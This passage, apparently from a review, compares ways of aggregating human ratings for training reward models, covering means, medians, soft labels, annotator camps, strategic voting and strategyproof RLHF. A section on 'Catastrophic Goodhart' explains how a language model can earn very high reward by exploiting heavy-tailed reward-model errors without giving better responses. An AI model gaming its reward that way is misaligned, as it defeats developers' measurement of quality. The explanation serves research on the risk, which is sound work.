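
Zhang and colleagues also trained models on HelpSteer2's ratings with squared error. With every rating included, the average gap was 0.68 points for agreed pairs and 0.57 for diverging ones, a modest difference in the expected direction. But the average gap was 0.69 for pairs with strong preferences on both sides. There were only 69 such pairs, so small differences between these averages could be due to chance.

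The models probably learned which features annotators usually prefer, but not which ones they disagree about. A long, well-formatted answer may get a high score whether annotators all like it or disagree about its length. The models did assign smaller score gaps to ties, so they could often detect when two responses were about equally good. But annotators can also disagree about which response is better when the two are very different.

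A small gap is therefore a poor sign of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it could identify pairs with strongly diverging preferences, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and those trained on all the answers did no better overall than those trained on aggregated labels. Models that predict a spread of scores did better than chance, so the text does contain some clues to disagreement.

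*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) found a related weakness in a publicly available reward model trained on one-word verdicts about which response was better. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. For prompts with several good answers in datasets the model had not trained on, the correlation was 0.25.

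They then changed the loss so that the preferred response had to win by a margin, which ranged from 0 when opinion was evenly divided to 1 when it was unanimous. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers, and from 0.25 to 0.38 in the new datasets. So a single-score model can learn something about the size of a majority if the training data include it. But the result relies on three people's estimates of public opinion, and the margins came from a language model's simulated votes rather than from human disagreement.

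### Which labels train better models?

Whether aggregated labels make a reward model worse depends on what the model is for. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, they made little difference to how often the model picked the response that annotators preferred. Bradley-Terry models agreed with annotators on 66.3% of MultiPref choices when trained on aggregated labels and on 64.8% when trained on all the answers. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%. With squared error, models trained on every rating did slightly better than those trained on aggregated labels, at 67.5% against 66.9%.

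Studies of classifiers, which assign items to categories, also find that soft labels improve a model's confidence estimates more than its accuracy. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on two language datasets and one image dataset. Soft labels gave equal or better accuracy on all three, and reduced the distance between the models' predictions and the annotators' answers by 32% on average. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments, using soft labels instead of majority labels raised accuracy from 85.7% to 86.9%, and reduced the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from about 7 percentage points to about 2.

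*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. A model trained on majority labels classified about 80% of posts correctly when annotators agreed and 58% when they disagreed. A model trained on soft labels had almost exactly the same accuracy. A third model, which predicted each annotator's label separately and averaged the predictions, did slightly better on agreed posts but worse on disputed ones, at 54.5%.

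The models differed more in their confidence when wrong. On posts where annotators disagreed only about whether the content was hateful or offensive, the average confidence of wrong answers was 71% with majority labels, 65% with soft labels and 50% with separate predictions for each annotator. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that majority labels make models falsely certain about contested judgements. The direction of the result supports this, but confidence in wrong answers is an incomplete test, because even a well-calibrated model should be wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's measure covers both right and wrong answers, so it gives stronger evidence of overconfidence, though that evidence comes from images.

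These results come from classifiers rather than reward models. They carry over most directly to Bradley-Terry models, which also predict how likely people are to give an answer. Overconfidence could cause more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, because developers train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### A comparison of five aggregation rules

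In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how different labels changed the language models themselves. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales. The 1,761 responses had an average of 3.1 raters each. Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train seven language models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. DPO trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, and its loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss.

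They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and compared each trained model with its untrained version. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Mean, rounded to the nearest category | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | 0.146 |
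| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information, which majority vote and consensus filtering remove.

The amount of training data could explain part of this. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many judgements as keeping one label per response. Requiring full agreement leaves far fewer, because raters disagreed at least slightly in about 85% of cases. Requiring full agreement may therefore have given a poor result only because it left too little training data.

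Rounded means, majority votes and random raters make a fairer comparison, since all three rules give one label to each response. The mean did clearly better than the other two. But a random rater's expected rating is the mean rating, so those two rules have the same target. The gap between 0.146 and 0.229 therefore suggests that sampling variance mattered, since a label from one person is much noisier than a label from three. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh saw a similar effect with images. The score was 0.503 when they drew a new random vote for each image on every pass through the data, and worsened to 0.669 when they kept the same vote for 50 passes.

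Majority vote in this experiment was also partly random. When two raters disagree, or three raters give three different ratings, no rating is most common, so the rule picks one of them at random. If every rating on the scale were equally likely, three raters would all differ 48% of the time. Real ratings are less scattered, but frequent ties would help explain why majority vote did hardly better than a random rater.

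The experiment is also a limited test of which rule is best. A large fall in toxicity doesn't show that a model reflects its raters' views accurately, and Ali and colleagues did not compare the five rules on helpfulness. On a general-knowledge test, average accuracy across the seven models changed by about one percentage point or less under every rule. Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scoring on 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time. That is enough for a rough ranking of the rules, but gives less support to small differences, such as 0.242 versus 0.229.

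In a separate comparison, they reduced the ratings to simpler scales before training. Training on the five-point scale cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point scale and 0.198 for a two-way scale. This suggests that recording how strongly raters feel is useful even when developers keep every rater's answer. However, the two-way version also dropped neutral ratings, so it had less data.

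### More raters or more responses

Developers with a fixed budget have to choose between collecting several ratings for each response and rating more responses once each. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, reports that when choosing the better of two summaries, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer of three annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time.

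If the annotators had made independent mistakes and every comparison had been equally hard, three of them should have reached about 81% agreement with the researchers. The shortfall suggests that most annotators disagreed with the researchers on some comparisons, which adding more annotators wouldn't correct. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

Despite the gain, the OpenAI team usually collected one answer per comparison to cover more comparisons. They also found that removing data generally made the reward model less accurate. Answers that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but still helped. Ali and colleagues likewise got poor results when they kept only unanimous ratings.

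With one rating per response there is nothing to aggregate, so the loss alone determines how the model combines conflicting judgements of similar responses.

### The missing test of median labels

In two-way comparisons without ties, the majority label is the median vote and the soft label, the share of votes for one response, is the mean vote. Research on majority and soft labels is therefore also research on medians and means. There is much less evidence on graded ratings, and no published experiment seems to have compared reward models trained on median ratings with those trained on mean ratings.

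Ali and colleagues' results give only a hint of what such a test would find. With three raters, the median equals the majority's rating whenever at least two agree. When all three differ, the median is the middle rating, while majority vote picks one of the three at random. On a scale of 1 to 5, the middle rating equals the rounded mean in eight of the ten possible sets of three different ratings. Median labels might therefore have done better than majority vote, and perhaps come close to the mean, but that is a guess.

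*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* used medians to analyse results rather than to train a model. Groups of four or five people rated how much they agreed with statements written by different language models. The researchers summarised each group's agreement by its mean and its lowest rating, then repeated the analysis with medians, which they considered more suitable for ratings that only have an order. Their main conclusions did not change.

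Another experiment compared choosing among 16 candidate statements by the mean, the product or the minimum of the predicted ratings, and found no reliable difference in how much the groups agreed with the chosen statements. When one statement is clearly better than the rest, most reasonable rules will select it. The choice of rule matters more when the best candidates are close or opinion about them is split.

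A direct test of median labels would have to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the loss. Developers could train one model on panel means and another on panel medians, both with squared error, and a third on individual ratings with absolute error. All three should use the same ratings and weight each response equally. New annotators could then rate the test responses in panels large enough to estimate both the population mean and median, because a test that measured only one would favour a model trained to predict it.

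## What do the mean and the median do when annotators form camps?

If annotators form two camps, so that the same people disagree about many responses, the choice between the mean and the median determines how much influence each camp has.

### When the majority changes

When raters split into two camps, the median is the larger camp's rating, however small its majority. If 51 of 100 raters give a response a 5 and the other 49 give it a 1, the median is 5. If two of the 51 change their rating to 1, the median falls to 1, while the mean moves only from 3.04 to 2.96.

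The median also doesn't reflect improvements that only the smaller camp notices. Suppose 60 raters give a response a 5 and 40 give it a 1. A revised version raises the 40 low ratings to 4 and leaves the others at 5. Nobody prefers the original, but the median stays at 5, while the mean rises from 3.4 to 4.6.

The mean and the median can both mislead when the annotators differ from the people who will use the model. In the table below, one camp rates a response 5 and everyone else rates it 1.

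| Camp's share of annotators | Camp's share of users | Error in mean | Error in median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.8 | 4 |
| 51% | 49% | 0.08 | 4 |

The median is safer if the same camp has a clear majority in both groups, but the mean is safer when the camps are close in size, because a small sampling bias then causes only a small error in the mean.

Developers who know each annotator's camp and each camp's share of users can correct the bias by weighting the ratings. Coyne thinks this may be appropriate when annotators provide evidence of a community's views or have a say as its representatives, but probably not when they stand in for the designers. He also argues that annotators can speak for the public only if they are a random or representative sample of it. On that view, the median rating from an unrepresentative pool should not be treated as the public's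 judgment.

Even a representative pool can produce biased labels, depending on who rates what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies an organiser who uses people's past judgments to decide which items they will judge next. Everyone answers honestly, and the organiser cannot change how many items each person judges or how many people judge each item. In one test with the DICES safety data, 104 people each judged three conversations, and the training label was the share who called a conversation unsafe. A model trained on ordinary assignments flagged 15.6% of new conversations as unsafe, while one trained on steered assignments flagged 72.4%. The gap was much smaller in another split of the same data, where the figures were 0% and 5%.

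Those labels were means, but medians can be even easier to steer by choosing who rates which response. Suppose 100 annotators each rate three of 100 responses, with a panel of three for each response. Forty always give a 1 and 60 always give a 5. The mean labels average 3.4 across all responses under any assignment. If an organiser puts two of the 40 on each of 60 panels, the median is 1 for 60 responses. If the organiser instead fills 10 panels entirely from the 40 and puts one of them on each of the other 90, the median is 1 for only 10 responses.

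### When the smaller camp feels more strongly

The mean and the median can favour different responses even when everyone agrees on who the annotators should be. Suppose 100 annotators rate two responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Rating from 60 annotators | Rating from 40 annotators | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 3 |

Choosing B instead of A lowers the rating from each of the 60 by one point and raises it from each of the 40 by four. The case for the mean is that a large benefit to 40 people outweighs a small loss to 60. This holds even if the two camps use the scale somewhat differently, as long as the smaller camp's four-point gain is worth more than 1.5 of the larger camp's points.

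The case for the median is that each person should count once. Sixty people prefer A, and nobody should get extra influence by holding an opinion more strongly or claiming to.

However, the response with the higher median rating is not always the one most annotators prefer. Suppose three annotators rate response A 1, 4 and 3, and response B 2, 5 and 1, respectively. A has the higher median, 3 against 2, but the first two annotators prefer B. A developer who wants the majority's choice should count preferences instead of comparing medians.

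Stable camps also weaken the case for majority rule. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept losing a vote when there are many votes on different issues, since they may win some of the others. If the same 60% outvote the same 40% on thousands of responses, the smaller camp never wins, though the mean would give it some influence on each response.

The mean does not always favour compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user, who value summaries of different lengths as follows.

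| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

Here the medium summary, which everyone finds slightly useful, has the highest median rating. The short and long summaries have higher mean ratings, although each is worthless to two-thirds of users.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that letting a randomly chosen person decide can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a small group cares intensely and most people mildly disagree. They then estimated individuals' preferences in four datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. This pattern did not generally arise, and the welfare loss was limited. In the kidney and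 food data, people differed mainly in how strongly they felt, not in which option they favoured. However, the method infers strength of feeling from people's choices, so someone who chooses consistently can appear to care more.

### Why the mean invites exaggeration

So far, every annotator has rated honestly. Now suppose that 60 annotators think a response deserves a 4 and 40 think it deserves a 3, and each wants the label to be as close as possible to their own view. Their honest ratings have a mean of 3.6. The 60 find this too low and can raise it by giving a 5. The 40 find it too high and can lower it by giving a 1. If they all do so, the mean is 3.4, and no annotator can bring it closer to their own view by returning to their honest rating.

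People whose opinions were one point apart have now produced ratings four points apart. These ratings look the same as a 60–40 split between people who love the response and people who hate it. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, point to online ratings, where users may give extreme scores to pull the overall rating towards their view.

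Exaggeration can distort the ratings much more than it distorts their mean. *Assessing the extent of strategic manipulation* analyses large groups that set a number by averaging their votes. If the average honest opinion is at the midpoint of the scale, strategic voting moves the average by at most about a fifth of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 5, an honest average of 3 would end up between about 2.2 and 3.8. But the median of the exaggerated ratings in the example above is 5, even though nobody thought the response deserved more than a 4.

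If annotators know that the developer will use the median, they have no such reason to exaggerate. Someone whose honest rating is above the median can't raise the median by giving an even higher rating. A lower rating either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from the rating they want. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The median is strategyproof if each rater has a single preferred value for the label and likes other values less the further they are from it.

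Moulin (1980) proved in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* which strategyproof rules are possible when raters report only their preferred value. If a rule treats raters equally and never chooses a label they would all want to change in the same direction, it must be a median of their ratings and some extra values. The developer fixes these values in advance, and there must be fewer of them than raters.

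Adding fixed ballots to the ratings before taking the median makes it much more flexible. Adding two 1s to every five-person panel makes the label the second-lowest rating, so two warnings of danger are enough to lower it. Adding 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.2 instead gives the ratings 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 a label of 3.4, which is their mean. The label also equals the mean for any other five ratings that are all 1s and 5s. A developer can therefore treat extreme splits as the mean does without rewarding exaggeration. However, the label can differ from the mean when ratings are moderate. For example, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 would also get 3.4, although their mean is 3.6.

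This protection disappears when annotators care about which response wins. Suppose one annotator's honest ratings are 3 for A and 2 for B, while two others rate A 2 and 5 and both rate B 4. The medians are 3 for A and 4 for B, so B wins. If the first annotator instead gives A a 5, A's median rises to 5 and A wins.

### Strategyproof training

Annotators who want to influence a chatbot care more about its behaviour than about the label on one response. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that two existing methods for training on diverse preferences are not strategyproof. For one of them, a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

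They also prove that, with $k$ annotators and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one voter or choose only between two fixed options. Following one voter fails badly when everyone else disagrees, and choosing between two fixed options fails when everyone dislikes both. With five annotators, the worst-case loss is at least 80% of the best possible reward, but the result does not show that ensuring honest reporting would usually lose that much.

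To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of model parameters that makes the observed choices most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible parameters for each annotator.
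3. Take the median across annotators of each parameter separately, for every combination of plausible values.
4. Choose the language model behaviour with the best worst-case reward over those medians.

This is a median over annotators' fitted models, not over several people's ratings of one response, so it does not justify replacing the ratings 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 with a 5.

The method assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length or politeness, and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each annotator must compare enough varied pairs to reveal their weights. The developer must also be able to adjust the average level of each feature independently, which may be unrealistic if, say, more detail always means more length. Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, although the possible gain from lying shrinks as annotators make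 more comparisons. One part of the error bound grows with the number of annotators. If that number doubles, each annotator must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

Kleine Buening and colleagues aim for the highest average reward, and their proof relies on the median parameter being close to the average one in a large group. This can fail when the camps are unequal. Suppose 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4. As with responses A and B earlier, the average and the median conflict. The average is 1, so the model should have more of the feature, but the median is −1 however many annotators take part.

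Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more encouraging result by having the model give each response in proportion to its votes. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the model gives A 60% of the time. A false vote then only makes the annotator's less preferred response more likely, so nobody gains by lying. In their idealised setting, ordinary RLHF behaves this way if annotators always choose the response they prefer and developers train on the same mix of comparisons that the model will face in use.

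This is consistent with Siththaranjan and colleagues' finding that annotators can gain by misreporting, because that finding concerns the highest-scoring response. Annotators' incentive to misreport therefore depends partly on how hard developers push the language model towards that response.

### The average reward across groups

Shirali and colleagues argue that when users belong to types with different reward functions, a single model should aim for the average reward over types, weighted by the number of users of each type. They start from the fact that comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding 3 to all of one type's rewards shouldn't change which response the developer selects.

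Suppose two equally common types have the following rewards.

| Response | Type X | Type Y | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B has both the higher average and the higher minimum. If we add 3 to both of type X's rewards, the average becomes 5 for A and 5.5 for B, so B still has the higher average. But the minimum becomes 5 for A and 4 for B, so a rule that maximises the lowest reward now picks A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards avoid such reversals, and unequal weights would need a special justification.

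The argument is strong for comparisons but weaker for ratings. If 1 means "harmful" to everyone, a developer has grounds for comparing rating levels as well as differences, and protecting the group that gives the lowest ratings makes sense. Shirali and colleagues also accept that the choice is social and political, and that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof implies that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn the average reward, but a little information about annotators can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of annotator types. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of answers came from the same person is enough to estimate how much preferences vary and to approximately correct the training loss.

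With an answer from every type on every pair, developers can recover the average exactly by a surprising route. In the example, type X prefers B by 2 points and type Y prefers A by 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that both choose B rather than both choosing A are

$$\frac{\sigma(2)\,\sigma(-1)}{\sigma(-2)\,\sigma(1)} = e^{2-1}.$$

The log-odds are 1, which is the sum of the two types' reward differences and twice the difference in average reward. So a developer could learn the average by training only on pairs where both types agree. The types would agree only 32% of the time, so this would discard about two-thirds of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for more than three types, any loss of this kind that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the best behaviour must discard every disagreement.

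In a test with three simulated types of user, who preferred short, medium or long text, this approach raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers built the training set by redrawing each type's answers until all three agreed, so the test shows that the method can work but not that it is efficient.

### Separate models and the worst-off group

According to Shirali and colleagues, the more practical route is to train a reward model for each annotator type and average the models' scores. This uses all the data, but developers have to identify the types and then train and store several models. Halpern and colleagues report that developers typically group annotators by demographics or similar preferences.

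Park and colleagues tested separate reward models on comparisons of summaries, using 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five annotators who had contributed most. With Llama 3 8B, using one model for each annotator predicted choices significantly better than a single shared model, and so did using one for each of two clusters of annotators. Few annotators label that many comparisons, and dividing people into more clusters leaves less data for each model.

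Separate models remove the need to choose between the mean and the median only if each user gets the model that suits them. Halpern and colleagues list other options, such as showing several answers or picking a model at random. They also warn that close personalisation may reinforce people's existing views. If everyone must get the same answer, developers still need a rule for combining the groups' scores.

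One such rule chooses the response with the highest rating from its least satisfied group. In the 60–40 example, this favours B, whose lowest group rating is 3, over A, whose lowest is 1. The rule ignores group size, so it can leave a large majority much worse off. If 99 people rate one response 5 and another 3, while one person rates them 2 and 3, the rule chooses the second response, even though 99 people prefer the first.

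It can also be easy to manipulate. Park and colleagues consider a rule that takes the lowest probability any annotator gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose one annotator's honest probabilities are 60% for A and 40% for B, and everyone else's are 20% and 80%. If everyone reports honestly, A gets 33%. If the first annotator instead reports about 87% and 13%, A gets the 60% that annotator wanted, no matter how many others take part. Park and colleagues suggest charging annotators for the effect of their reports on others, but most RLHF projects have no way to do this.

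A welfare floor is a less extreme way to protect minorities. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average welfare provided that nobody falls below a set level, such as the welfare they would get if the model chose at random. The solution is still a weighted average, with extra weight for the people the floor protects. They tested this on the estimated preferences of 2,387 annotators of chatbot responses. Maximising average welfare, using ordinary RLHF and following a randomly chosen person's preferences each left some annotators worse off than random choices would. Floors limited that harm but reduced everyone else's welfare, and a small number of hard-to-satisfy annotators accounted for that reduction.

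### What each rule gives up

The following table sets out the main costs of each rule when camps disagree.

| Rule | Does strength of feeling count? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | Yes | Can overrule the majority and rewards exaggeration |
| Median rating | No | Can ignore gains and losses for the smaller camp |
| Training on individual votes | Not directly | A response that would beat every other may not come first |
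| Training on majority labels | No | Discards the size of the majority |
| Maximal lottery | No | May give different answers to the same prompt |
| Best score for the worst-off group | Yes | Can impose large losses on everyone else |

Training on individual votes ranks responses by Borda count, which also makes scores sensitive to near-duplicates. In the earlier example, if C were a slightly worse copy of B, B would beat A only because of the copy. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this is a practical problem. They describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Ratings avoid the problem if annotators judge each response on its own.

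A maximal lottery picks a response at random, using probabilities set so that no other set of probabilities would win more votes on average. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks that response, so it would pick A in the 60–40 example. If majority preferences form a cycle, it gives several responses a chance of being picked. Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries have nearly the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare among rules that use only anonymous comparisons. By the same measure, always choosing the response with the highest Bradley-Terry score can be at least twice as bad when annotators choose very consistently.

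A real reward model may lose the advantages of the rule behind it. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, considers models whose scores are weighted sums of features. When trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, these models can rank B above A even if every annotator prefers A. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and a better fit on other pairs can outweigh a unanimous preference on one. The models can also fail to match the majority's ranking when other weights would match it exactly.

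Micha describes an alternative, based on the Copeland rule, that avoids both failures by requiring the model to respect unanimous preferences. It still counts how many people prefer each response, not how strongly they prefer it.

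## What happens when ratings have long tails?

Often only one or two raters differ greatly from the rest. The usual argument for the median in that case assumes that values have no fixed limits, so it is weaker for ratings from 1 to 5 but applies fully to the scores that reward models produce.

### Stray ratings on a closed scale

If one of $n$ raters switches from one end of a 1–5 scale to the other, the mean moves by $4/n$, which is 0.8 points in a panel of five and about 0.04 in a panel of 101. When the ratings are split almost evenly between 1s and 5s, the same switch can move the median by 4 points in either panel.

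Suppose 60% of careful raters give a response a 5 and the other 40% give it a 1, while careless raters give everything a 1. Once careless raters make up more than a sixth of a large panel, fewer than half the ratings are 5s, and the median drops from 5 to 1. By then the mean has fallen only from 3.4 to 3.0.

The median is more accurate than the mean when the careful raters agree. Suppose every careful rater would give a 5, but a tenth of all raters choose a rating from 1 to 5 at random. In a panel of five, at least one rating falls below 5 about 34% of the time and lowers the mean. The median is wrong only if at least three ratings fall below 5, which happens less than 0.5% of the time.

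Careless, random ratings matter less once a reward model learns from many responses. If a tenth of all ratings are random, every population mean moves a tenth of the way towards 3, which narrows the gaps between responses but leaves their order unchanged. Hostile raters can change the order because they choose their targets. Two of them can turn five ratings of 5 into 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, which lowers the mean to 3.4 but leaves the median at 5.

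### Scores without limits

In Tukey's example, a contaminated normal distribution, the stray values had the same centre as the rest but a wider spread. The table shows how their share and spread affect whether the median is more precise than the mean. The other values have a standard deviation of 1, and the last two columns give the sampling variance in large panels, multiplied by the number of raters.

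| Share of stray values | Their standard deviation | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 1% | 3 | 1.08 | 1.59 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.99 | 1.60 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 10% | 10 | 10.90 | 1.90 |

If 1% of the values come from a more widely spread group, the median becomes a more precise estimate than the mean once that group's standard deviation is about 7.8 times that of the rest. If 10% do, a ratio of three is enough. Ratings from 1 to 5 cannot have a standard deviation above 2, so a ratio of 7.8 is possible only if the other ratings almost completely agree.

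Outliers on one side of the centre also bias the mean, and adding raters does not reduce this bias. If 10% of the values lie 10 points below the centre, the population mean falls by 1 point and the median by 0.14. If they lie 100 points below, the mean falls by 10 points, while the median still falls by 0.14.

Reward models can produce extreme scores even when annotators are limited to a fixed scale. The reward models trained on *HelpSteer2* compute scores with a linear layer, whose output is unbounded, so an unusual response could score well above the top of the annotators' scale. Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed scale.

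*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when developers train a language model on scores whose errors have a long tail, the model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying very close to its starting point and giving no better responses.

For example, suppose errors in the reward model give one response in a million a score above 1,000. A language model that produced such responses 1% of the time would gain roughly 10 points of average reward or more, while drifting by about 0.08 on the usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one response in a trillion scored above a million, the language model could gain as much by producing those responses once in 100,000 responses. It would then drift by only 0.00015, so a penalty on drift would barely discourage it.

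Kwa and colleagues also scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one model's scores for random strings were harder to classify. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors had short tails too. They note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, so developers could clip scores to a fixed range, though all texts scoring above the maximum would then be tied.

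### A small camp or a long tail

Suppose 90 raters give a response a 5 for safety and 10 give it a 1. The mean is 4.6 and the median is 5. The ten may have read the scale backwards, or they may be pharmacists who noticed that the recommended dose would harm people with kidney disease. A developer should ignore the low ratings if they are mistakes and follow them if they came from the pharmacists, but the ratings are identical in both cases.

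The mean doesn't solve this problem, because if everyone gives another response a 4, both the mean and the median still rank the possibly dangerous one higher. A developer who takes such warnings seriously needs a separate rule, such as sending any response that several raters call dangerous to an expert.

Small panels make a minority group of raters look even more like an outlier. If 10% of the population would object, a panel of five includes no objectors 59% of the time, exactly one 33% of the time, and two or more 8% of the time. When a panel includes any objectors, it has just one about 80% of the time.

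The same ambiguity arises outside AI. *How to Address Non-normality* compares boys' and girls' access to primary school across countries. Ordinary methods find a significant advantage for boys, but methods that discard or pull in extreme values do not. Pakistan and the Central African Republic had some of the largest gaps, at 16% and 15%. These figures are unlikely to be mistakes and may point to a group of countries with something in common.

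Asking raters how confident they are doesn't always help. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) constructs two yes/no questions with opposite correct answers. In both, two-thirds of people vote yes with 67% confidence and one-third vote no with 83% confidence. Since the votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, no rule that uses only those can get both right.

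One solution is to ask people to predict how others will answer, and then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people in one study wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who correctly said no expected to be outnumbered, so "no" received more votes than predicted. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, this method made 21% fewer errors than majority vote.

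In the example with 100 raters, suppose the 90 expect 2% of raters to call the response dangerous, and the 10 expect 15% to do so. The average prediction is 3.3%, well below the actual 10%, so the method picks the answer of the 10. If everyone knew that about 12% of raters read the scale backwards, the average prediction would exceed 10%, and the method would pick the answer of the 90. The method requires a correct answer that the minority can know, so it suits questions of danger better than questions of taste.

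Developers can also ask raters for reasons. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required raters to explain each choice in a sentence or two. If ten raters mentioned kidney disease in their explanations, developers would be unlikely to mistake their ratings for careless ones.

### Rules between the mean and the median

Trimmed means lie between the mean and the median. *Robust statistical methods and the credibility movement of psychological science* points out that trimming about 50% from each end leaves the median. The share trimmed from each end is also the breakdown point, according to *A robust cusum control chart for median absolute deviation*. Winsorising keeps the number of ratings the same but replaces the extreme ones with the nearest remaining values. With either method, the developer has to decide in advance how many ratings to treat as extreme.

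If a developer trims $k$ of $n$ ratings from each end and averages the rest, changing one rating on a 1–5 scale can move the result by at most $4/(n-2k)$. With five raters and one rating trimmed from each end, the limit is 1.33 points, compared with 0.8 for the mean and 4 for the median. A developer could also average only the three ratings that agree most.

| Rule | 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 |
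|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Winsorised, one at each end | 5 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Trimmed, one from each end | 5 | 3.67 | 3 |
| Three closest ratings, averaged | 5 | 5 | 1.67 or 4.33 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 3 |

With five raters, trimming and winsorising remove a lone objector's influence but leave a pair of objectors with most or all of theirs. In effect, an objection is treated as a mistake unless at least two raters share it. A group that makes up 10% of raters will usually have only one member on the panel when it appears at all, so these rules would usually discard its view.

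Keeping the three closest ratings selects the tightest cluster, wherever it is, so it can drop more ratings from one end than the other. For the ratings 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the three lowest and the three highest are equally close together, so the label depends on how the developer breaks the tie.

### How HelpSteer2 chose its labels

*HelpSteer2* describes this kind of selection in detail. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, and the team then processed the ratings as follows:

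1. Three annotators rated each response.
2. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it. The average was 3.41 annotators, which implies that about a fifth of the responses needed extra ones.
3. The team kept the three annotations that agreed most.
4. The contractor, Scale AI, reviewed the annotations and removed those from annotators it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others.
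5. The team removed a prompt and both its responses if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than two points. This cost about 10% of the samples.

Altogether, the filtering removed about half of all annotations.

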